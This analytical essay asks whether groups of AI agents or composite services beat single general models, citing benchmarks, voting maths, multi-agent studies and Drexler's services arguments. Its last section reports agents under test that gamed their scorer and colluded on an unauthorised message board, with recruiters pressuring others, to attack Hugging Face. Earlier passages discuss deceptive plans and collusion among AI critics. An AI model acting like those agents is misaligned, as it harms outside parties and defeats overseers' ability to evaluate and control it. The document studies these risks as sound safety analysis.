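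An experiment in chip design compared a narrow system with agents running on a general model. The task was to arrange the calculations of an image-recognition network on a chip so as to minimise the energy used multiplied by the time taken, so lower scores are better. DOSA, a method that engineers had developed for this kind of problem, averaged 80.2. A single agent running on the general model Gemma averaged 43.1, and a market of agents running on the same model averaged 39.3. Moving from the narrow method to a general model nearly halved the score, and dividing the work among agents reduced it by about a further 9 per cent.

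The market did not always preserve specialisation either. In an experiment with scientific questions, competition made a specialist noticeably more general. Early successes sometimes involved long exchanges in which one agent carried out a step and another checked it. One took ten steps and involved five roles. Over time, the agents that did the work also acquired instructions for checking it. A later question about purifying proteins took only three steps, although agents for checking and for recalling the literature were still available. Descendants of one agent were responsible for nine of the eleven successful runs, and instructions that had evolved on physics problems also helped with chemistry and biology. Some later questions still needed a long exchange.

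### Composite records and single models

Records on difficult benchmarks give another comparison, with much stronger models. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. On 3 February 2026, a composite system by the developer Johan Land led the benchmark with 72.9 per cent. By 12 February, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent.

Something similar happened in mathematics. In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician, another composite, scored 48 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of that tier, which Epoch had released in June after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the original questions may explain some of the co-mathematician's failures.

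Both cases fit Shah's expectation that structured systems will do best for a while and then lose to more integrated ones. But there are only two cases, and the later systems benefited from newer models. Testing whether the co-mathematician's structure is still useful would require putting Astra inside it and comparing the result with Astra alone. The composite systems also relied on general language models, so their losses don't show that narrow services would lose to general ones.

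The winners may not count as single systems. Google describes Deep Think as exploring several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. A customer sees one answer, but the product organises many attempts by the same model, which is part of what a composite does. It's unclear from Astra's score alone how many lines of work it pursued before answering.

The software around a model can matter more than any of these differences. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness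 that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the information it has in front of it.

The harness alone produced those 37 points, without a better model or a team of specialists. So when a composite beats a single model by 10 points, or loses to one, the winner may simply have better memory management. A benchmark table that sorts systems into "composite" and "single" is therefore weak evidence about whether specialisation works.

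### What a fair comparison would need

A useful experiment would compare at least three systems built at the same time with the same total budget. The first would consist of narrow models, each trained from scratch for its own domain, and an orchestrator with no general knowledge. The second would divide the work among specialised versions of one general model. The third would be that general model working alone, with access to every tool the others have.

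The budget would have to include training, unsuccessful designs and every hidden attempt at an answer. Otherwise a team could make its system look efficient by leaving some of the resources it used uncounted. Each system should also get the best harness its developers can build, since a harness designed for one may handicap another. Experiments that give groups of agents and single agents equal computing power address part of this problem, but they usually build both from the same general model, so they leave out narrow systems.

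The choice of tasks matters just as much. Some should fall within one domain, where specialists ought to be strong, while others should cross domains without warning, such as a drug trial that turns out to raise a question of patent law. The researchers should also introduce new kinds of task after the systems are complete and measure how much time and money each system needs to learn them. Drexler's case depends heavily on the result of this last measurement because it relies on development services.

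If the narrow models did as well as the other systems on cross-domain and new tasks, that would support the 2019 picture. If the specialised versions of the general model won, that would support something closer to Drexler's later view, in which general models make specialisation easy. The researchers should then vary how often people use each system, because a general model could easily win after a thousand uses and lose after a billion.

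## When does a group of AI systems outperform its best member?

Services that run on the same few general models could still achieve more together than any of them could alone, much as people with similar schooling do in a company. That depends on whether the group gains more from working together than it loses to coordination. Since 2025, researchers have measured these gains and losses in groups of language-model agents. The agents in these studies are general models given different roles, often copies of one model, rather than narrow services.

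### What a group can gain and lose

The simplest gain comes from working in parallel. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed to find the answer. A group found it because a lead agent divided the job among several others that searched at the same time. Each agent also had its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, so together they could read far more than one agent could.

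The members of a group may also know different things. If one agent can read a hospital's records and another can read the results of a drug trial, together they can answer a question that neither could answer alone.

A second agent can catch the first one's mistakes, which helps most when a mistake is easier to spot than to avoid. A group also usually does more computation than a single agent. One agent working for five hours might do as well as five agents working for an hour each. Researchers who ignore this in their experiments will mistake the effects of extra computation for the effects of teamwork.

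However, information gets lost whenever one agent summarises its work for another, and an agent that receives a wrong figure may build on it without noticing. Communication also takes more effort as the group grows. A group of *n* agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if every agent talks to every other, 4 agents have 6 conversations to keep up, 10 have 45, and 100 have 4,950. With an orchestrator, 100 agents need only 100 conversations, but a single system has to read and make sense of all the reports.

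### Voting on every step

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. The system will complete the job with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Now suppose three such systems do every step and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If they make their mistakes independently, the group gets a step right with a probability of

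0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

and completes all 100 steps about 97 per cent of the time. None of the systems has become more accurate, but a slip by one of them no longer ruins the job.

If the three systems always make the same mistakes, they vote unanimously even when they are wrong. Their success rate stays at 37 per cent, and the job costs three times as much.

Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. If all three systems share half of their mistakes and make the other half independently, they will complete the job about 60 per cent of the time. Adding voters hardly helps, because voting cannot remove mistakes that every voter makes. Even an unlimited number of voters would reach only 61 per cent.

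The timing of the vote also matters. If the three independent systems voted only on the finished job, at least two of them would have to complete all 100 steps without a mistake. The chance of that is about 30 per cent, lower than the chance of one system succeeding alone. Voting works much better on small pieces of work, but someone must first find a way to divide the job.

Voting also requires members who are usually right. If three independent systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only 35 per cent of the time. On a very hard problem, perhaps one agent in fifty finds the solution, and a vote would reject it. The group then needs a way to recognise a correct answer, such as a program that checks proofs.

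### Do copies make the same mistakes?

Copies of one model share their training, so if it led one copy to misunderstand a rule of tax law, the others misunderstand it too. Different instructions can make one copy more sceptical than another, but they don't supply the missing knowledge. Voting among three copies therefore gains almost nothing for mistakes like this.

But language models also make slips. They usually choose their words partly at random, so a copy may lose count in one attempt and not in the next. We have no reason to expect two copies to slip in the same place, so voting should remove most slips.

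Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found signs of both independent and shared mistakes among copies of a model. They had OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini model answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps of a puzzle twice, and no step went wrong both times. If the model made about one mistake per thousand steps, each run contained about ten. About ten steps would have gone wrong twice if the mistakes were identical, and almost certainly none if they were independent. But on the full puzzle, a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds before the copies settled on an answer.

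The steps of this puzzle are simple and very similar, so most mistakes in it are probably slips. In law or medicine, a model can be confidently wrong about a fact, so the errors of its copies are probably less independent than they are in this puzzle.

### A million steps without a mistake

The puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *D* disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading language models working alone succeeded reliably with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

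Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh copy of the model. Each copy saw the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It had to answer with the next move and the position that would result. Copies kept answering until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the vote is right with a probability of

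1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With one mistake per thousand answers, requiring a lead of two votes would solve the whole puzzle about 35 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of three would solve it 99.9 per cent of the time. The method can handle such long tasks because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). Rambling answers were wrong unusually often, and discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. When an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

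This is a remarkable gain in reliability, but people had already supplied the strategy and defined the steps, which was the part of the work that needed insight. A short conventional program could also have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, and they leave planning to later work. The system therefore fails the condition that people must not supply the missing ability, and it has no breadth, since it solves one puzzle. It may not need many agents either, because a single agent that cleared its memory after each move and attempted every move several times would be doing the same thing.

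The puzzle is also unusual in that correct moves are bound to add up to a correct solution, whereas in most work correct steps may not. One agent might write software that stores dates with the day first, while another writes software that reads them with the month first. Both programs could pass their own tests and still fail together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) therefore argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, and notes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed.

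Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents choose the steps. In a preliminary version, some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, which is difficult for language models. But people already know how to break multiplication into smaller steps, and the researchers leave open whether there are important problems that no one can break up this way. Ngo thought writing an essay was one such problem.

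### How groups go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of language-model agents working in groups built with seven popular frameworks. From a close reading of 150 records, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three classes: flaws in the system's design, such as a poorly specified role; agents misunderstanding each other or working at cross purposes; and failures to check the result. Agreement between the human experts who applied these categories was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

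The paper was a response to the finding that groups of agents often scored barely higher than single agents on popular benchmarks. Its catalogue of failures shows where teamwork adds opportunities for error. The catalogue alone can't show how much of the shortfall comes from teamwork, because single agents also misread instructions and forget to check their answers.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which agents estimated probabilities. In one, the agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. In the other, the agents worked in a pipeline, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Shaw saw the opposite of the first case in 1932, when human groups mostly rejected suggestions that were wrong. Criticism improves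 a group's answer only if the critics can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Anthropic met more basic problems while building its research system. Early versions sometimes started 50 agents for a simple question, or had agents that distracted one another with constant updates. When the lead agent told the others only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The engineers fixed much of this by teaching the lead agent to give each of the others a goal, a format for the answer, suitable sources and clear limits.

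### Comparing designs on a fixed budget

The broadest controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (This is a different Kim from the one who studied simulated conversation in reasoning models.) They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group:

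- independent agents, whose answers a final component simply joined together,
- a centralised group with an orchestrator,
- a decentralised group whose members debated with each other, and
- a hybrid with both an orchestrator and some direct discussion.

All the designs had the same tools and instructions and an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table gives the single agents' average success rate on each of the six benchmarks and the relative change in that rate with a group, from the worst group design to the best.

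| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Change with a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Finance Agent | Analysing companies | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
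| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

On average, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously between tasks. On Finance Agent, the centralised groups succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time. One agent could study the news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to study these subjects one at a time and usually didn't get far enough with any of them.

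In PlanCraft, by contrast, a single agent did better than a group. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite into place and crafted the wall, all in three turns. A centralised group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took no time, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful. The group used its budget discussing a job that was too short to divide and had to be done in order.

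Independent agents did especially badly, with an average success rate of 37.0 per cent against 46.6 per cent for single agents. These groups had several chances to make a mistake and no means of catching one, because the final component didn't compare the agents' answers or take a majority. The result therefore isn't evidence against voting. The paper also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra work that failures of coordination cause during a run. The proportion of tasks that ended in failure was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for groups as for single agents.

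The budgets may also not have been equal. Centralised groups and single agents succeeded about equally often overall, yet the paper reports roughly three times as many successes per thousand tokens for single agents. That isn't possible if groups and single agents used the same total number of tokens. Perhaps the fixed budget covered reasoning but left out some of the messages. If so, the groups had more computation than intended, and their poor results on most of the benchmarks are stronger evidence against grouping agents.

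### Size and mixture

Adding agents made the groups much slower. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns to the formula

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴

where *n* is the number of agents. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of *n*, so this is slightly slower growth than a group in which everyone talks to everyone would have. The formula predicts about 69 turns for 6 agents and 157 for 10, compared with an average of 7.2 for one agent. Those are extrapolations from groups of about three or four. On a fixed budget, more turns leave each agent with less room to think.

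In a separate test with up to nine agents, groups running on the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised groups running on Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents developing web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight, although total token use kept rising as groups grew. Better ways of organising agents could change these numbers, so neither result establishes a natural limit on group size, but both are far below the thousands of members that a collective superintelligence might have.

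If copies of a model share blind spots, combining different models should help. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralised mixtures scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than groups of only the stronger model. Decentralised mixtures gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. On this benchmark, the variety a weaker model added seems to have helped less than its lower ability hurt. These models all learned from broadly similar material, so models trained in very different ways might complement each other better.

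The mixed groups also provide some evidence against the idea that a smarter orchestrator could suddenly give a network general capability. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, the first arrangement also beat a group made up entirely of strong models, by 42 per cent to 32. A good orchestrator could not make up for poor work by the other agents here, but it may still matter a great deal when agents have to find each other in an open network.

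### Why one agent often does as well

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a mathematical reason to expect single agents to do well on equal budgets. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that pass between the agents of a group. If the messages are made from *C*, then

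I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. An agent with the full context could always write the same messages for itself and then do whatever the group would have done with them, so having the full context can't put it at a disadvantage.

The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of the information it has. Real models overlook facts in the middle of long documents and are easily distracted by irrelevant ones. Tran and Kiela point out that a group that filters the material and passes on a good summary may then do better. The inequality also doesn't cover agents that find new information. In Anthropic's example of the board members, the agents' messages contained names that the single agent had never found.

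Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as the founding date of the university that a certain building's architect attended. They used four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and compared a single agent with five kinds of group under the same total limit on thinking tokens. In the simplest kind, a planner divided the question into steps, one agent after another solved them, and a final agent combined the results. In the other four, the agents worked on separate parts at once, took different roles, debated, or answered independently and let a judge choose.

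With only 100 tokens, groups did better, but no design could reason usefully with so few. At every larger budget, the single agent had the best score or one statistically indistinguishable from the best. With 500 tokens, for example, it averaged 39.0 per cent across the models and two sets of questions, compared with 38.0 per cent for debate and 37.6 per cent for the step-by-step group. These differences are small, but they suggest that using a group brought no benefit at these larger budgets.

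There were exceptions. On one set of questions, with a budget of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 60.0 per cent correctly alone and 66.0 per cent in both the debating and the step-by-step groups. The budgets may not have been equal in practice. A single Gemini agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below its allowance, whereas groups called the model several times and produced more reasoning in total. Telling the single Gemini agents to examine possible interpretations before answering improved their results in many of the tests, which suggests that they had stopped thinking too early.

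These questions are hard for groups because each fact depends on the previous one and the model receives no new information along the way. The study is therefore consistent with the large gains Kim and colleagues found in finance.

### Paying for more computation

Anthropic reports that its research system, in which Claude Opus 4 leads a group of Claude Sonnet 4 models that do the searches, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal evaluation. It doesn't claim to have given the two the same budget. In its data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and groups use about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance.

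Anthropic concludes that groups work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on a problem. That makes the 90.2 per cent improvement much less impressive for a company choosing what to buy, because a single agent might also have improved with four times as many tokens. Anthropic was also describing its own product, and outsiders can't inspect the test it used.

However, a way to make good use of more computation could be very important for the prospects of superintelligence. An experiment with equal budgets measures which design makes the best use of a fixed amount, but not how much each could achieve with a budget a thousand times larger. A single agent eventually fills its context window or, like Gemini, stops thinking, and a group may be able to continue beyond that point. The group should then be compared with other ways of spending the same money, such as letting one agent make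 repeated attempts or giving it better software for managing its memory.

A group of agents can also work faster than a single agent. Anthropic cut the time for complex research by up to 90 per cent by running several agents at once and letting each use several tools at once. A single agent working through the same number of tokens in order could not have done that.

### Do better models need groups less?

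Kim and colleagues found that groups stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. An agent that is usually right leaves little for others to correct, but coordinating the group takes just as much work. In the table, groups did worse than a single agent or gained very little on the three benchmarks above that level. On the two benchmarks that the researchers added later, the rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

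The paper presents this as its most robust result, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that. The single agent's success rate, taken alone, passes both of the stricter tests, but this shows only that groups do better on tasks that single agents also find easier. The threshold depends on how that success rate interacts with the number of agents, and this interaction passes neither test. The tendency is plausible, but the 45 per cent figure is only a rough guide.

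Other work suggests the same. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which groups helped less as the underlying models improved. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Composite systems also briefly held benchmark records in 2026 before newer models passed them, which fits this pattern.

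Cemri and colleagues, however, don't expect better models to fix the failures they catalogued. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their warning that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient", because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation. The two findings are compatible, since better models may leave less to gain from a group while many of the ways for a group to fail remain.

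But a threshold based on success rates moves with the difficulty of the work. A model that can analyse one company without help may struggle to analyse an entire industry, and a group could help again there. This is close to what Shah expected, which was that structured systems would always handle the hardest tasks at any given time. Models from late 2026 are far stronger than the ones in these experiments, so the tasks on which groups helped in 2025 are probably a poor guide to where they help now.

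### From better teams to superintelligence

Groups do best when the work splits into independent parts, when somebody can check the parts, and when there is more material than a single agent can handle. Broad searches and company analysis meet these conditions. Groups do worst when each step changes the situation for the next. They also struggle when every member needs to know everything the others know, which is why Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit in 2025.

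Some of the scientific research that might lead to superintelligence is easy to divide among agents. They can split up a thousand experiments or search the literature of ten fields at once. Deciding that a whole theory rests on a mistake is harder to divide. We can learn little about that kind of work from the experiments on groups of agents, because those experiments used tasks with known answers that an ordinary expert could find.

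A large group has one clear advantage on hard problems if it can recognise a solution. Suppose one attempt in a thousand produces a correct proof, and a program can check proofs reliably. Then 3,000 independent attempts will produce at least one correct proof about 95 per cent of the time. The group could therefore perform well above the usual level of its members. But copies of a model could not find a solution that the model is unable to think of, unless they build on each other's partial results. A single agent with enough time could also make the same 3,000 attempts.

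Meyerson and colleagues are more optimistic. They believe that today's language models already have nearly all the raw intelligence that superintelligent systems would need, and that what remains is mostly arranging them. Their experiment supports the part of this claim that concerns reliability. A superintelligence would need that reliability to carry out plans of a million steps, but it would also need the ability to come up with such plans.

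None of these studies tested whether narrow systems can combine to produce an ability in a domain none of them was built for. Every group consisted of general language models that could all read the instructions, understand the other agents' messages and attempt most parts of the task, so the results don't transfer easily to Drexler's original picture. Narrow systems built by different methods might make more independent mistakes than copies do, which would make voting very effective. But only systems that can do the same step can vote on it; a document parser can't judge whether a translator has chosen the right word. A group of narrow services would therefore need several different systems for each kind of work to benefit from voting, as well as something that understands enough of the whole task to divide it.

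## Would a system of services become an agent itself?

A group of AI services could become very capable and still do only what its clients ask, or it might start to act like one large agent with goals that no client gave it. When Drexler wrote his 2019 report, people who discussed AI safety often assumed that a system of rational AI agents must itself behave as a single agent. He calls the case for this assumption "extraordinarily weak".

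The assumption is based on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose choices meet certain reasonable conditions acts as if it were maximising a utility function. That is, it acts as if it assigned a number to every possible outcome and chose whatever gave the highest number on average. One condition is that the agent's preferences aren't circular.

Drexler points out that these conditions are easy to meet. A program that does nothing meets them, and so does a program that acts only once, because inconsistency requires at least two actions. He also argues that a system of services may not maximise a utility function, even if every service in it does.

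### Majority choice in a circle

Suppose a manufacturer must choose between suppliers A, B and C, and asks three services to rank them. The cost service ranks them A > B > C, the delivery service B > C > A, and the quality service C > A > B. The system then chooses by majority.

The cost and quality services prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. The cost and delivery services prefer B to C, so B beats C. But the delivery and quality services prefer C to A, so C beats A. A utility function for the whole system would have to satisfy

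u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)

and no numbers can. If the manufacturer starts with C and pays a small fee for each change of supplier, the majority will vote to switch to B, then to A, and then back to C. The manufacturer will have paid three fees to end up where it started, although each service was perfectly consistent.

Drexler adds that a client may want its services to disagree, for example when one proposes an action and another criticises it. He also thinks that treating a group of agents as one entity hides a useful option, because a client can always take a question to one agent and then to its competitor.

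However, a different rule can make the same three services consistent. Suppose they give scores out of 10 and the system adds them up:

| Service | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Delivery | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Quality | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 18 |

Each service still ranks the suppliers as it did before, but the system now prefers C to B and B to A, and the total works as a utility function. An overseer that considered the rankings of all three services and then followed its own would have the same effect. Majority voting can also let one component decide the result by setting the order of the votes. The system will choose C if it compares A with B first and then the winner with C, but it will choose A if it starts with B and C.

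Drexler is therefore right that a system of rational services need not maximise anything, but it could easily do so. Engineers would even have a reason to make the system consistent, because an inconsistent one could pay three fees and gain nothing.

### Groups with views of their own

Tomašev and colleagues take up an idea from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group can be an agent with beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members. A corporation is the usual example.

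A bank's lending decisions show how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose the bank lends only if the borrower can repay and the collateral is sound, and three services assess a loan. The first rates both conditions as met and recommends lending. The second rates only the borrower's ability to repay as met, and the third rates only the collateral as sound, so both recommend refusing. Two of the three services rate each condition as met, so if the bank decides each condition by majority vote, it will lend even though most of the services recommend refusing.

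The bank can't follow all three majorities without contradicting itself. It could have the services vote on the two reasons and let the decision follow from them. It would then lend, although two of its three services would have refused. Its decisions would fit its stated reasons from one loan to the next, but nobody could predict them from what each service would decide on its own.

This kind of group agency requires nothing mysterious and is quite harmless. A bank that reasons consistently about loans does not aim to do anything else. To resemble the unified agent that worries people, a group would also need broad abilities and a lasting goal that people could not easily change.

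Drexler notes that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler cognitive systems, and concludes that the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern". But he expects researchers to get plenty of practice dealing with it, because services will routinely interact in unwanted ways while they are still fairly weak.

### A planner and an executor

A lasting goal is dangerous partly because of what an agent needs to achieve it. Bostrom argues that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. For example, extra resources would not help a translation program that finishes its job in a second.

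In an online exchange with Rohin Shah in 2019, Wei Dai asked why somebody couldn't build a dangerous agent just by connecting a few services. Shah answered with an example in which one service spends an hour producing a plan for a long task, and another carries out the next step of the unfinished plan. Both jobs are bounded, and together the two services could do almost anything, but Shah claimed that the pair would not have dangerous subgoals.

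Dai asked him to suppose the planner's task was to cure cancer. Even a planner that stops after an hour could produce a plan that involved deceiving anyone likely to interfere, or one that caused human extinction. A person could read the plan and reject it, but someone in a hurry to build a powerful agent might remove that step and train the planner to write for the executor instead of for people.

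Shah conceded he had been wrong. The subgoals would still exist, but in the plan rather than in either service. He felt this made the problem different in kind and easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why. He did point out that people can inspect a written plan or have another service predict whether humans would approve of it, whereas a unified agent might hide its plans and resist changes to its goal. He also noted that nobody had trained the planner and executor together towards one long-term goal, so what they pursued would depend on what somebody asked for.

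These advantages depend on people keeping the plan readable and taking the time to read it. The planner and executor can also become more like an agent without any new component. If the executor reports each result and the planner revises the plan, they can pursue a cure for years, even though each is limited to an hour of work at a time.

### The pressure to add an overseer

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo describes two pressures that could turn a system of services into something close to a unified agent. The first is to remove people. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy that one AI system recommends or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The services might then merge into one system that makes the decisions, and its owners might give it an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo,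 Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

But Drexler also argues that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. If a major decision takes 30 days and the board discusses it for two of them, leaving out the board saves little time, and the board might prevent a terrible mistake. This argument is fairly convincing while the rest of the work is slow. But the board becomes more of a bottleneck as AI services speed up the rest of the work. This follows from Amdahl's law, which Branwen applied to human approval of trades.

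Ngo's second pressure is the need to coordinate services. Combining many of them to do an unfamiliar job requires a broad understanding of the world, so developers might train an overseer to coordinate them. The overseer would have to start long projects, monitor them and change course, which is hard to fit into short episodes with a definite end. If it had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue it, even if each had only modest abilities.

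Ngo expected Drexler to answer that the overseer could consist of bounded services. In that case, Ngo thought, their real disagreement was about whether such an overseer could compete with an integrated one. This is a form of their earlier dispute about whether complex work divides well, but it matters more here because an integrated overseer could undo much of the safety gained by dividing everything else.

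### Tendencies that no part intends

A system might also pursue some of Bostrom's subgoals without an overseer. Drexler uses the word "tropism" for tendencies of a whole system that come from local incentives rather than a plan. Biologists use it for responses such as a plant growing towards light, which the plant does without planning to.

Drexler goes through the subgoals in turn. Services tend to survive because people scrap software that is useless or breaks itself. Security services protect other programs from tampering, which preserves those programs' goals. Research services make AI more capable, competition improves hardware and software, and useful services earn resources. In each case the system as a whole moves towards the subgoal, while each service performs a limited task. He says the global economy already works like this.

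He warns against treating such tendencies as the will of a superintelligent agent. It may help to think of an economy as wilful, but it doesn't follow that the economy will scheme to become an agent.

Whether a system has a will or only a tropism affects what could go wrong. An agent with a will can foresee that people might switch it off and take steps to prevent it. A system with only a tropism lacks that foresight, and people can often redirect it by changing the incentives, as a gardener can turn a plant by moving the lamp. But incentives are hard to change when people depend on them. For example, an economy can keep burning coal for decades after nearly everyone in it has heard about the damage.

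### Why collusion might be fragile

Services could also collude against their clients. Drexler considers a set of superintelligent question-answering systems in which some propose answers and others look for mistakes. The proposers might give deceptive answers, and the critics might not report them.

He thinks collusion between the systems would be fragile. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who make repeated decisions that everyone can see, who all know this about each other, and who can succeed even if some of them refuse. Developers can reverse these conditions by using many different systems, giving them opposing objectives and limited information, and resetting them between questions. He argues that developers would often do this anyway to get better answers. Systems that never change also can't negotiate with each other.

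Variety matters here for the same reason as in voting. If each of ten critics has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a false answer, all ten miss it about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰). If the critics are copies that always make the same choice, they miss it 70 per cent of the time.

Narrow systems can collude in a weaker sense. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating. That conflicts with the idea that collusion needs general intelligence. It doesn't conflict with Drexler's argument, which depends on developers preventing systems from adapting to each other over many rounds, as these algorithms were free to do.

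### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents organised themselves. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

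OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure their hacking skills, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. Those agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed signs of other agents, and began to use an unauthorised message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack.

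At first the agents mostly asked each other for help. Then one agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. The agents adopted signals for claiming a task or telling others to stop, but they still got into conflicts.

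Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, who were often agents with little budget left. The recruiters sometimes put considerable pressure on them. METR thinks the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with much more time.

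They all wanted the automated scorer to give them a passing mark. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They mistakenly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. Greenblatt's (2026) summary lists other reasons that agents gave for joining, such as looking for solutions to particular tasks or getting access to shared infrastructure. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined.

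Comparing the incident with Drexler's conditions is more informative than asking whether it refutes him:

| Condition that makes collusion easier | Was it present? |
|---|---|
| Few actors | No, about 1,200 agents used the board |
| Success does not require everyone | Yes, one agent's discovery could help all the others |
| Similar actors | Yes, one internal OpenAI model did most of the work, and the agents faced similar tasks |
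| Repeated, visible decisions | Yes, the agents could read each other's messages for days |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Largely, because the board provided it |

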